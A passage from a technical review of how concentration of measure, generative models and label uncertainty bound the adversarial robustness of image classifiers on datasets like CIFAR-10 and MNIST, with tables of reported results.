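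Tilting a component whose entries are nearly equal takes a high power. An entry 90% as large as the largest is still 43% as large at s = 8 and falls below 1% only at s = 44. Prescott and colleagues found that small increases in the power hardly changed the expansion, so they used larger steps to save time.

No theorem guarantees that this search finds the best half space. It explores only the paths from each component to the axis of that component's largest entry, so it may never reach some axes. For Gaussian data under ℓ∞, where the best half space thresholds the most variable coordinate, one could simply test each of the n coordinates. For other data, a direction between a component and an axis might be better, and the search can find such directions.

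Computing the principal components takes time of order mn² + n³ and memory of order n². Each candidate half space then takes about mn multiplications, or 92 million for 30,000 CIFAR-10 images. With n components and S powers for each, the total is of order mn²S. This total grows in proportion to the number of images, whereas the time for greedy placement of balls grows with the square of that number. The half-space method also has no number of shapes to tune and, unlike k-means clustering, doesn't depend on random starting points. Prescott and colleagues needed about two days to run their method on samples of many sizes for CIFAR-10 at 16/255. They estimated that the rectangle method would take at least five times as long.

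### Results on Gaussian data

The first test used the same Gaussian data on which the rectangle method had failed. With α = 0.05 and ε = 1 under ℓ∞, the search found a half space with probability 5.20% that expanded to 26.37%. The true value of h is 25.95%, and the rectangle method had given 89.75%. The small difference from the true value comes mainly from the starting region being slightly larger than 5%. By the Gaussian formula, the best possible region with probability 5.20% expands to about 26.6%, so the half space was optimal to within sampling error. With α = 0.5, the estimate was 84.18% and the true value 84.13%.

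These results test the search but not the choice of half spaces, since the isoperimetric inequality guarantees that a half space is optimal here. The search is harder than it looks because a standard Gaussian varies equally in all directions, so the principal components of a sample point in random directions. A half space across a random direction would expand to nearly 100% at ε = 1. The method succeeds only because it tilts the components. Some of the 784 components have one entry well above the rest. If that entry is 1.5 times the next largest, raising both to the power of 20 makes the ratio more than 3,000.

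### Results on images

For the image collections, Prescott and colleagues combined the training and test images and split them at random into two halves. They searched on one half and measured the resulting region on the other, and did this for five splits. The table gives the average shares of the held-out images alongside the rectangle method's results.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Half space, error region | Half space, expansion | Rectangles, expansion |
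|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.22% | 1.35% | 3.64% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.24% | 1.52% | 5.89% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.25% | 1.75% | 7.24% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.27% | 1.98% | 9.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.14% | 5.28% | 8.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 5.22% | 5.68% | 13.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.22% | 6.28% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.19% | 7.34% | 28.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 5.33% | 6.04% | 11.56% |
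| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 5.34% | 6.82% | 14.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5.24% | 8.01% | 18.87% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5.23% | 5.56% | 10.17% |

(For Fashion-MNIST at 0.3, Prescott and colleagues print 17.46% for the rectangles. That is Mahloujifar and colleagues' figure for the training images; their figure for the test images is 18.87%.)

The half space expands less than the rectangles in every row, and the gap grows with ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the half space also starts slightly smaller (5.22% against 5.94%), but this is far too little to explain a difference of nearly 12 percentage points in the expansions. The rectangle method's high figures therefore came from the method rather than the images.

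On CIFAR-10, a half space defined by a single coordinate might contain the images in which one colour value at one pixel is unusually low. An adversary with ε = 8/255 can push an image into this region only if that value is within eight brightness steps of the threshold, and few images are that close. Changing other pixels makes no difference. The effect should be even stronger on MNIST, because few pixels have a grey value just short of a threshold. This is consistent with the very small expansions there, even at ε = 0.4.

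The convergence curves show how the estimates change with the number of training samples. Prescott and colleagues measured each resulting region on a separate set of 30,000 samples. On the Gaussian data, about 1,000 training samples brought the estimate to within one percentage point of the true h. On MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, several thousand images brought the estimate close to α. They report that the half-space method needed about a tenth as much data as the rectangle method to converge.

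A curve can level off before the estimate reaches h, because the estimate may have reached only the best value among half spaces or the best that the search can find. For the Gaussian data, h is known, so comparing the estimate with it shows whether the two match. For the images, h is at least α, so the estimate can exceed h by no more than it exceeds α.

### How much room is left for h

For an error rate of 5.22% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, h lies between 5.22% and 6.28%, apart from sampling error, because h is never below the error rate. Intrinsic robustness therefore lies between 93.72% and 94.78%. A shape other than a half space could lower the estimate of h by at most 1.06 percentage points.

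The same reasoning gives a range of 0.50 points for MNIST at 0.3 and 0.33 points for SVHN at 0.01. The widest ranges are 2.77 points for Fashion-MNIST at 0.3 and 2.15 points for CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Each range is also the most adversarial risk, beyond the ordinary error rate, that concentration could make unavoidable in that case. The narrow ranges support Prescott and colleagues' conclusion that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these image datasets.

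A different family of sets gives a similar result. Zhang and Evans ran their greedy search with ten cubes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 5,000 images for the search and another 5,000 for measurement. Ignoring labels, they found a region of measure 4.76% that expanded to 7.64%. At 16/255, a region of measure 5.30% expanded to 12.11%. The cubes expand more than the half spaces, especially at the larger ε, but at 8/255 both methods give estimates of h below 8%.

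We can also check whether a value as low as 6.28% is plausible. The following calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that a typical CIFAR-10 pixel value has a standard deviation of about 0.25. For Gaussian data, the single-coordinate formula from earlier then gives an expansion from 5.22% to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.0522) + (8/255)/0.25) = Φ(−1.498),

which is about 6.7%. At 16/255 it gives 8.4%, compared with the measured 7.34%. The formula predicts somewhat more growth than the measurements show, but the scale is right. An exact match would be surprising, because pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1 and do not follow a normal distribution. Some coordinates may also vary more than the typical one, and the search can choose among them.

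### Sampling error and a certificate from held-out images

Half spaces have VC dimension n + 1, and their expansions are half spaces too, so Prescott and colleagues could apply the generalisation theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues directly. For half spaces, its guarantee of accuracy δ fails with probability at most

32·exp((n + 1)·log(m + 1) − mδ²/32).

Half spaces therefore require on the order of n log n/δ² images, without the extra factor that rectangles and balls need for the number of shapes.

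The theorem still gives no guarantee at realistic sample sizes. With 30,000 images and 3,072 coordinates, the first term in the exponent is about 31,700, while the term that offsets it is only about 2 for δ = 0.05 and would be only about 940 even for δ = 1. Guaranteeing an accuracy of five percentage points would take roughly 800 million images. That is far fewer than the roughly 600 billion needed for 40 rectangles, but more than 13,000 times the size of CIFAR-10. For the Gaussian data, a guarantee with δ = 0.01 would take about 5.6 billion samples, although in practice the estimate was that accurate after about 1,000.

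The theorem requires so many samples because it covers every half space and every possible distribution at once. As with the rectangles, the published figures depend only on the shares of held-out images that fall in one set and in its expansion. By Hoeffding's inequality, for any set chosen without looking at the m test images, the share of test images in the set differs from its true probability by δ or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mδ²). With 30,000 test images, the error is below 0.8 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of pixels.

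Guaranteeing the bounds for the region and its expansion together raises the margin slightly, to 0.85 points. For a split with the average CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, the half space then has a true probability of at least 4.37%, and its expansion has one of at most 7.13%. So with 95% confidence, h(0.0437, 8/255) is at most 7.13%, and intrinsic robustness at that error rate is at least 92.87%. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a wider margin than necessary for small shares. The ordinary standard error is only 0.14 points for a 6.28% share, and about 0.06 points for the 1.06% of images that the expansion adds.

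The certificate requires that the search not use the test images, but a modest leak would have little effect. Even if the search had used them to choose the best of 300,000 candidate half spaces, the 95% margin for each share would be only about 1.6 percentage points.

This certificate does not show whether a better half space exists. That hardly matters for the images, because α already limits how much better any set could be. It would matter for data on which the best half space found expanded from 5% to, say, 40%, because either a poor search or a truly concentrated distribution could produce that result.

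### The classifier that matches the half space

A hypothetical classifier whose errors fill exactly the half space would have a robustness of 93.72%. Prescott and colleagues leave open whether anyone could learn such a classifier without already knowing the true labels.

There is reason to think that the matching classifier would be extremely hard to learn. If there were only two classes, someone who had learned it could reverse its answers inside the half space, whose location they know exactly, and obtain a classifier that never errs. Learning the matching classifier is therefore at least as hard as learning a perfect one in that case. With ten classes, reversing the answers no longer works, but the classifier must still be right about every input outside the half space.

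An error region can nearly match the best half space and still be far less robust. In the earlier Gaussian model, with 3,072 independent coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 0.25, a classifier's errors might fill the best half space plus a second one in a random direction with a probability of only 0.1%. More than 99% of inputs lie within 8/255 of the second half space, so a classifier with 5.1% error could lose almost all its robustness because of the last 0.1%. Photographs do not have independent Gaussian coordinates, so the effect on them may be weaker.

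Zhang and Evans raise a more general form of this objection. The intrinsic robustness of all classifiers with risk at least α may be much higher than the best robustness among classifiers that some learning method can produce. They are therefore not surprised that trained networks fall well short of the limit implied by concentration. They also object that the estimate ignores class labels.

Neither objection changes the estimate of h. If a learning method cannot produce robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, something other than the concentration of the images must be the obstacle. But the half space does not show how to train a better network, and better training will not necessarily reach 93.72%.

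### Other norms, larger images and other data

The method works for any ℓp norm with p at least 1, but Prescott and colleagues report experiments only for ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, tilting a component does not reduce ‖w‖₂, which is always 1, so there is less reason to expect a large gain over the original method of Gilmer and colleagues. The half space in that method, across the first principal component, is one of the candidates that Prescott and colleagues search.

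Half spaces are not always the better family under ℓ2 either, since Mahloujifar and colleagues' balls did better on MNIST. Zhang and Evans later used the half-space search as a baseline on CIFAR-10, for ℓ∞ at 8/255 and ℓ2 at 0.5.

All these collections consist of small images. A brief literature search found no application of the half-space method to larger images or other kinds of data, though some may exist. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that researchers typically ran experiments only on image collections. They warn that the papers' findings may not carry over to other fields.

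Similar results should hold for larger photographs under ℓ∞, because the expansion of a half space across one coordinate does not depend on the number of pixels. Anyone could check this by recording the brightness of a single pixel across a large collection of photographs.

Other kinds of data may need a different method. Xiong and colleagues describe attacks on malware detectors in which the attacker adds or removes whole features of a program. The natural way to measure such a change is to count the features that differ, and the distance formula for half spaces does not cover this measure.

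## Estimates based on generative models

A search over sets gives only an upper bound on h, so it cannot rule out robust classifiers. To obtain a lower bound, some researchers have replaced photographs with images from a generator, a neural network that turns random noise into pictures.

The generator g maps a latent vector z of d independent standard normal values, with d often about 100, to an image g(z). Both of the main studies used GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which the generator is trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. If g is smooth, the concentration of the Gaussian extends to the generated images, which puts an upper limit on robustness for those images. The limit applies to photographs only to the extent that the generated images resemble them.

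### From Gaussian noise to images

A generator has Lipschitz constant L if moving z by a distance t never moves the image by more than Lt. Let E be any set of generated images with probability α.

1. Let A be the set of latent vectors that g turns into images in E. A has probability α under the standard Gaussian.
2. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the vectors within ε/L of A have probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L).
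3. A latent step of ε/L moves the image by at most ε, so all these vectors produce images within ε of E.

Therefore h(α, ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L). *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proves this inequality for ℓ2. The same argument works for any norm on the images, as long as L is measured in that norm.

The table shows the effect of L for a classifier with 5% error and an image perturbation of size ε = 3.

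| L | Guaranteed latent step, ε/L | Adversarial risk is at least | Robustness is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 25.95% | 74.05% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 8.9% | 91.1% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 5.3% | 94.7% |

A classifier with 5% error can be at most 95% robust, so the limit of 94.7% at L = 100 adds almost no further constraint. That limit may also be unachievable, because h could be far above 5.3% if the generator stretches distances a hundredfold in only a few places.

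Overestimating L leaves the limit valid but weaker than necessary, while underestimating L makes the limit too strict and possibly false.

### A limit for every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that some increasing function ω satisfies

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂)

for all z and z′. A Lipschitz generator has ω(t) = Lt. The assumption is more general because ω(0) may be above zero, which allows the generator to jump between separate groups of images.

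They used the prediction-change definition, which does not require the classifier to make any errors. For a perturbation of size η, let t = ω⁻¹(η), so that a latent step of size t changes the generator's output by at most η.

1. The classifier divides the latent space into regions, one for each label. For label i, let Φ(a_i) be the probability of all the other regions together.
2. Expand those other regions by t. By the isoperimetric inequality, they now have probability at least Φ(a_i + t), so they have taken in at least Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i) of region i.
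3. From any of these newly covered vectors, a latent step of at most t changes the label and changes the image by at most η.
4. Adding up over the labels, a perturbation of size η can change the label of at least a share Σ[Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i)] of the images.

A latent step of 0.67 is enough to change the label of half the samples when there are two equally common labels, and 0.36 is enough when there are ten. Both steps are short compared with a latent vector of 100 coordinates, which typically has length 10.

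For two labels, the bound is exact if the classifier splits the latent space with a flat boundary and ω describes the generator's stretching exactly. Classifiers with more fragmented regions are much more vulnerable. Fawzi and colleagues considered a classifier whose two labels alternate between latent cubes of side 1, like the squares of a checkerboard. With 100 latent coordinates, their formula implies that a step of 0.05 is enough to change at least 99.4% of the labels, compared with 4% for a flat boundary.

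The theorem applies to every classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if people are robust to small perturbations, a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space cannot be an accurate model of natural images.

### Perturbations inside and outside the generator's range

In this proof, the perturbed image is always one that the generator can produce. Fawzi and colleagues define in-distribution robustness as the size of the smallest such perturbation that changes the label. An attacker can also use images outside the generator's range, so the unconstrained robustness is never higher than the in-distribution robustness and may be much lower.

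Changing the classifier can narrow this gap to a factor of two. Given an input, the new classifier finds the nearest image in the generator's range and returns the old classifier's label for that image. Suppose an attacker moves a generated image x by a distance s. Since x is in the generator's range, the generated image nearest to the perturbed input is at most s from that input, and therefore at most 2s from x. If the old classifier gives the same label to every generated image within 2s of x, the attack fails. The new classifier has to search the generator's range for every input.

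Fawzi and colleagues trained GANs with 100 latent coordinates on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table gives the perturbation size that is enough to change the label of a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the average length of an image.

| Dataset and training | Upper limit | Trained networks, in-distribution | Trained networks, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 0.36 | 0.031 to 0.033 | 0.0039 to 0.014 |
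| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.10 | 0.0048 to 0.0059 | 0.00020 to 0.00023 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacks | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

For any CIFAR-10 classifier, perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most a tenth of an image's norm can change the predicted class of at least a quarter of the generated images. A tenth of an image's norm is very roughly 1.4 to 3, depending on whether pixel values are centred on zero, which is several times the customary limit of 0.5.

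The limits are at least ten times the in-distribution robustness of the trained networks, but much of this gap may come from the smoothness assumption. When Fawzi and colleagues measured perturbations in the latent space, where the theorem doesn't need that assumption, the limit was 0.016 times the average length of a latent vector. On the same scale, the networks' robustness was 0.0061 to 0.0066 on SVHN and 0.0025 to 0.0036 on CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues doubted that the image-space limit was tight.

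### A separate generator for each class

A continuous generator that produces both 3s and 8s must also produce intermediate shapes as z moves from one to the other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* by using a conditional generator, which in effect has a separate function g_i for each class i.

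They also required smoothness only locally and only for most latent vectors. For all but a share δ of them, a step of length at most r must move the image by no more than L_i times the step. If class i has probability p_i and the classifier's error rate on it is α_i, then

adversarial risk ≥ Σ p_i Φ(Φ⁻¹(α_i) + ε/L_i) − δ,

provided that rL_i ≥ ε for every class. This theorem uses the error-region definition, so its limits are comparable with 1 − h.

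To estimate L_i, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 latent vectors and compared each with 2,000 random neighbours within a distance of 0.5. They recorded the largest ratio of image change to latent change for each vector, then took the 99.9th percentile of these maxima. Their estimates under ℓ2 include 7.8 for the digit 3, 10.3 for the digit 4 and 14.5 for jeeps.

They then trained classifiers on generated images and attacked those classifiers. ImageNet10 consists of generated photographs from ten ImageNet classes, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The error rates in the formula were 1.5% for the digits and 15% for ImageNet10, close to those of the most accurate robust classifiers.

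| Generated data | ε (ℓ2) | Upper limit | Best trained classifier under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| MNIST | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10 | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet10 | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet10 | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The error rates alone limit robustness to 98.5% and 85%. Even at ε = 3, the theorem lowers these limits by only 1.3 and 5 percentage points.

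The correct limits are probably higher still. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random neighbours give too low an estimate of L, because few of them lie in the direction of greatest change. If a generator stretched only one of 120 latent directions, the largest estimate from 2,000 random neighbours would be about a third of the true constant.

The published limits also match the version of the theorem for classifiers with at least 15% error in *every* class. A classifier that mislabels all of one ImageNet10 class and half of another also has 15% error overall, but the same calculation then gives a limit of about 84.3% at ε = 3.

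Zhang and colleagues trained a single GAN on all the MNIST digits and estimated L = 27.01. They report that at this value Fawzi and colleagues' theorem is vacuous for ε below 3. That can be true only of a simplified version of the theorem, because the exact sum is positive for every ε. For ten equally common labels, the exact sum implies that a perturbation of size 3 can change the label of at least 18% of the images. Some of those changes may be correct, since even a perfect classifier must change its answer somewhere between an image of a 3 and an image of an 8.

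The large gap between the limits and the trained classifiers' robustness does not by itself show that better classifiers exist, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for a lower bound on intrinsic robustness. Any classifier can be modified to answer correctly everywhere outside the generator's range. An attacker then gains nothing by leaving the range, so the modified classifier's robustness equals the original's in-distribution robustness. Intrinsic robustness must be at least this high.

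The researchers measured in-distribution robustness by searching the latent space for nearby generated images that the classifier mislabelled. It was much higher than unconstrained robustness and closer to the upper limit, especially on ImageNet10. But the search is difficult, and the measured robustness is too high whenever it misses an adversarial example, so the figures estimate a lower bound without guaranteeing it. The half-space results, which come from real images, are firmer evidence that concentration leaves room for robustness.

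### Why an accurate generator gives a weak limit

The limit is strict only if L is small, but a generator that matches varied data needs a large L. Salmona and colleagues proved this for data in two equally common Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart. Any Lipschitz generator that reproduces them has

L ≥ σ exp(D²/(8σ²)).

For D = 6σ, L is at least 90σ, and for D = 10σ it is at least about 268,000σ. A generator with a smaller L puts too many images in the gap between the clusters. Using one generator per class removes the gaps between classes, but a single class can still contain separate clusters.

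Even when the data have no clusters, the generator must stretch the latent space somewhat. In *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply an inequality that bounds the variance of each generated pixel value by the average squared length of its gradient with respect to z. Under ℓ∞, L must therefore be at least the standard deviation of the most variable pixel value.

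This limits what the method can show about the usual ℓ∞ perturbations, though none of these papers mentions it. If the most variable pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25, then at 5% error and ε = 8/255 a single Lipschitz constant cannot give a limit below 93.6%, whatever the generator's design. This is the exact value for Gaussian data with the same variation. Under the error-region definition, the method therefore cannot show that concentration makes CIFAR-10 classifiers highly vulnerable to perturbations of that size.

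The strength of the bound depends on L relative to the length of the images, and a larger latent dimension d does not necessarily reduce that ratio. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, about √d. If no label covers more than half the images, a perturbation of length 2L can then change the label of more than 80% of them, and 2L is small compared with √d when d is large and L is not. But adding 9,900 unused coordinates to a generator that has 100 changes neither its images nor its L before scaling. After scaling, L and √d are both ten times larger, so their ratio stays the same. At d = 100, √d is 10, while the published limits imply a scaled L of roughly 6 for CIFAR-10 and 22 for SVHN, so neither generator is smooth enough to make 2L small compared with the length of the images.

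### The difference between generated and real images

Prescott and colleagues object that these limits hold only for simulated distributions, which may differ from the real ones. Fawzi and colleagues had already partly addressed this with another theorem. Let W be the smallest average distance by which one must move real images to give them the generated distribution. For a generator with Lipschitz constant L and ten equally common labels, the average unconstrained robustness on real images is at most about 0.47L + W. This bound is useful only if W is also small, and Fawzi and colleagues do not estimate W.

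Generated data may also be more concentrated than real data, which would make the limit too strict. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, trained GANs and a diffusion model on 10,000 points from a Cauchy distribution, which produces frequent extreme values. The generated points matched the centre of the data but included no extreme values.

Probability density is a poor check on whether a generator matches real images. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (Krusinga, Shah and colleagues, 2019) calculated the density of GAN images from how much the generator locally stretches its latent space, then trained another network to predict the density of any image. When the GAN was trained on MNIST without any 1s, the predicted density was still highest for 1s. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, the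 predicted density was higher for MNIST 1s than for most CIFAR-10 images. A region can have high density but contain almost none of the probability if its volume is tiny. The paper did not derive a limit on robustness.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, have largely replaced GANs for generating images. A brief literature search found no work since 2023 that uses a diffusion model to calculate an upper limit on robustness, though some may exist.

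The closest work, *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025), proves that a diffusion model's output is approximately concentrated if, with high probability, no sampling step increases distances. It also shows that the norms of images decreased at each step in a model of 64-by-64 ImageNet photographs. This is only partial support for the assumption, because a step can reduce every image's norm and still move two similar images apart. Even if the assumption holds, L need not be small. The initial noise has standard deviation t₀, so L can be as large as t₀ relative to standard Gaussian noise.

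Without that assumption, Tam and Dunson bound the spread of the output by the product of the Lipschitz constants of the steps. If each of 1,000 steps stretched distances by just 1%, the product would be about 21,000, and the resulting limit on robustness would be useless. The true Lipschitz constant of the whole process could be much lower, but it is unlikely to be small. In Salmona and colleagues' experiments, diffusion models reproduced separate clusters better than GANs, probably because applying a network many times produces a much larger overall Lipschitz constant.

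Diffusion models can also serve as classifiers. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) bounds how quickly such a classifier's output can change as the image changes. This bound certifies the robustness of that one classifier but doesn't give an upper limit on the robustness of all classifiers.

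## Estimates that take class labels into account

Because h depends only on the images and the distance, replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one would not change it, even though nobody could then train a classifier to label new images correctly. Zhang and Evans argue from this that h cannot give a realistic limit on robustness. The set that expands least may lie where no trained classifier would make its errors.

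### Two Gaussian clusters

They illustrate the objection with inputs drawn equally often from two Gaussian clusters, centred at θ and −θ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The true label is the sign of θ·x, so the class boundary runs midway between the clusters. They prove that, under ℓ2, the region that expands least is a half space at the edge of one cluster, on the side facing away from the other.

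1. Fix how much of each cluster the region contains. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the expansion takes in at least as much of each cluster as it would for a half space, and a single half space can reach both minimums at once.
2. Choose how to divide the region between the clusters. The expansion is smallest when the division is as uneven as possible, and a half space at the outer edge of one cluster is the most uneven choice.

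For example, let θ have length 3, with σ = 1, α = 5% and ε = 1. A region that holds 10% of one cluster and almost none of the other expands to 38.9% of that cluster, which is 19.5% of all inputs. A half space that holds 5% of each cluster expands to 25.95% of all inputs.

The best region in this example begins 4.28 from the class boundary. Its inputs and all their neighbours have the same label, so even a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example would classify them correctly. Zhang and Evans expect a learned classifier to make errors near the class boundary instead.

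In this example, however, moving the errors to the boundary hardly changes the result. Suppose a classifier learns a boundary parallel to the true one but 1.72 away from it. Its errors are the 5% of inputs between the two boundaries, where a reasonably accurate classifier might well err. These errors expand to 20.6% of inputs, only about one percentage point above the minimum, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. Measurements are needed to determine whether labels matter more for photographs.

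### Label uncertainty

To find out where errors are plausible, Zhang and Evans measure how far people disagree with an image's assigned label. Let c be the assigned label and η_y the share of people who would choose label y. The label uncertainty of the image is

1 − η_c + (the largest η_y among the other labels),

and the label uncertainty of a region is the average over its images.

If everyone agrees that a picture labelled "cat" shows a cat, the score is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If 50% of people say "cat", 40% "dog" and 10% "frog", it is 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A score of 1 means that another label is as popular as the assigned one. A score of 2 means that everyone agrees on a different label, so the image is almost certainly mislabelled.

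The scores come from CIFAR-10H, a collection in which Peterson and colleagues (2019) recorded how people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (Zhang and Evans also write that some 400 images score above 1.2, which is impossible if only about 200 score above 0.7.)

They then scored the images that various networks misclassified. As networks became more accurate, the average score of their errors rose, whether or not the training included attacked images. This average was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the leading robust models on RobustBench, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. The models therefore do make more errors on images that people find difficult.

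For at least 77% of the images that these models got wrong, the assigned label was still people's first choice, as it is whenever the score is below 1. Scores are never negative, so with an average of 0.23, at most 23% of the errors can score 1 or more.

### The estimate with a label constraint

Zhang and Evans add a condition to the definition of h. They minimize μ(E(ε)) over sets with μ(E) ≥ α *and* label uncertainty at least γ. The two-step proof that links h to intrinsic robustness still holds, so 1 minus this minimum is the highest robustness a classifier can achieve if its error region meets both conditions. With γ = 0, the new condition has no effect. They chose γ = 0.17, the bottom of the label uncertainty range for the leading models.

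They adapted their greedy search with cubes or balls to consider a shape only if the images it would add have an average score of at least γ.

For ε = 8/255 and 8% ordinary error, they estimate that robustness can reach at most about 82% when labels are taken into account, and about 90% when they are ignored. The best model at the time reached 66%. They conclude that uncertain labels may explain the vulnerability of classifiers better than concentration does.

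But like the other estimates that come from a search, 82% is a lower bound on the limit, apart from sampling error, so the true limit may be higher. The search is also stricter than the problem requires, because every cube has to reach the threshold by itself, while the definition would allow a region that combines many clear images with a few very uncertain ones.

The figure is a lower bound, so it limits how much labels can explain. The best model failed on 34% of images under attack, and 8 of those percentage points are ordinary errors. Concentration alone can make at most about 2 more points unavoidable, and concentration combined with the label condition can make at most about 10 more unavoidable. At least 16 points remain that neither explains.

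Some of the difference between 90% and 82% may also come from the method, because the paper's baselines without labels include the half-space search, and half spaces tend to expand less than cubes. The fair comparison uses the same search at γ = 0. Zhang and Evans give these results for α = 0.05, averaged over five repeats.

| Norm | ε | Robustness, γ = 0 | Robustness, γ = 0.17 | Difference (points) |
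|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 93.86% | 92.61% | 1.25 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 92.36% | 90.98% | 1.38 |
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 87.89% | 83.83% | 4.06 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 93.51% | 91.70% | 1.81 |
| ℓ2 | 1.0 | 92.22% | 87.75% | 4.47 |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 | 91.82% | 82.87% | 8.95 |

At 8/255 the constraint lowers the estimate by only 1.4 points, and the constrained estimate had a standard deviation of 1.0 point between repeats. The effect is much larger for long ℓ2 perturbations. It also seems to grow quickly with the error rate, since the constrained estimate at 8/255 falls from about 91% at 5% error to about 82% at 8%. This drop could come from the images themselves or from the greedy search running out of good places for its cubes.

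The choice of γ is also somewhat circular, because it comes from the models whose vulnerability the estimate is meant to explain. The limit therefore applies to classifiers whose errors resemble those of existing models, and a different kind of classifier might not be subject to it. But in the measurements, more accurate networks made errors with higher scores, so future networks would probably meet the condition too.

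The condition is hard to verify from a sample. If sample shares are accurate to within δ and the recorded choices of label differ from the true shares by δ_η on average, the paper's theorem bounds the error in a region's estimated score by (4δ + δ_η)/(α − δ). With α = 0.05, δ = 0.005 and perfectly recorded choices (δ_η = 0), this bound is 0.44, far more than the threshold of 0.17.

Few datasets have human scores. Zhang and Evans tried to replace them with confident learning, a technique that uses a trained network's predictions to find likely labelling mistakes, but the images it picked out matched the human scores only weakly.

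### Abstaining on uncertain images

If uncertain labels cause much of the vulnerability, a classifier should become more robust when it can abstain on images with uncertain labels. Zhang and Evans tested this on a network that Carmon and colleagues had trained in 2019 to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. They let it abstain on the 2% of test images with label uncertainty scores above 0.7. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 89.7% on all test images to 90.3% on the rest, and its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%.

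Label uncertainty picks out vulnerable images well. By these figures, about five in six of the removed images were vulnerable, compared with two in five overall, and no choice of 2% could have raised robust accuracy above 60.7%. But abstaining removed only about 1.7 of the 40.5 percentage points of failures, and the rest came from images with scores of 0.7 or less. A deployed system would also have to estimate the scores, because people would not have labeled its inputs.

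### Matching examples from two classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use labels differently. They adopt the corrupted-instance definition, under which an attack succeeds when the classifier's answer differs from the original image's label. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are similar enough, an adversary can turn both into the same picture. The classifier can give that picture only one label, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two originals.

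Under any ℓp norm, changes of size at most ε can move two images to the same point exactly when the images are at most 2ε apart, because their midpoint is then within ε of both. Two images from different classes conflict if they are this close. Let M be the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be formed using each image at most once. Every classifier makes at least one error per pair under attack, so with k images in each class, its error rate under attack is at least M/(2k).

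Some classifier achieves this minimum. For a finite sample, this follows from König's theorem on bipartite graphs. The theorem implies that the largest possible number of matched pairs equals the size of the smallest set of images that includes at least one from every conflicting pair. A classifier can get the images in that set wrong and classify all the others correctly.

As a toy example, put class A at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line and class B at 4, 8 and 9.

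| ε | Pairs in conflict | Most pairs that can be matched | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2–4, 3–4 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2.5 | 1–4, 2–4, 3–4, 3–8 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1–4, 2–4, 3–4, 2–8, 3–8, 3–9 | 3 | 1/2 |

At ε = 1 there are two conflicts, but both involve the point at 4, so only one error is unavoidable. A classifier with its boundary at 5.5 misclassifies that point and classifies the other five correctly under any permitted perturbation. At ε = 3 no classifier can do better than guessing.

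The method is named after optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Here, the cost of moving probability between two images is 0 if they are at most 2ε apart and 1 per unit of probability otherwise. If the two classes are equally common and the minimum total cost of turning one into the other is C, the minimum error is (1 − C)/2.

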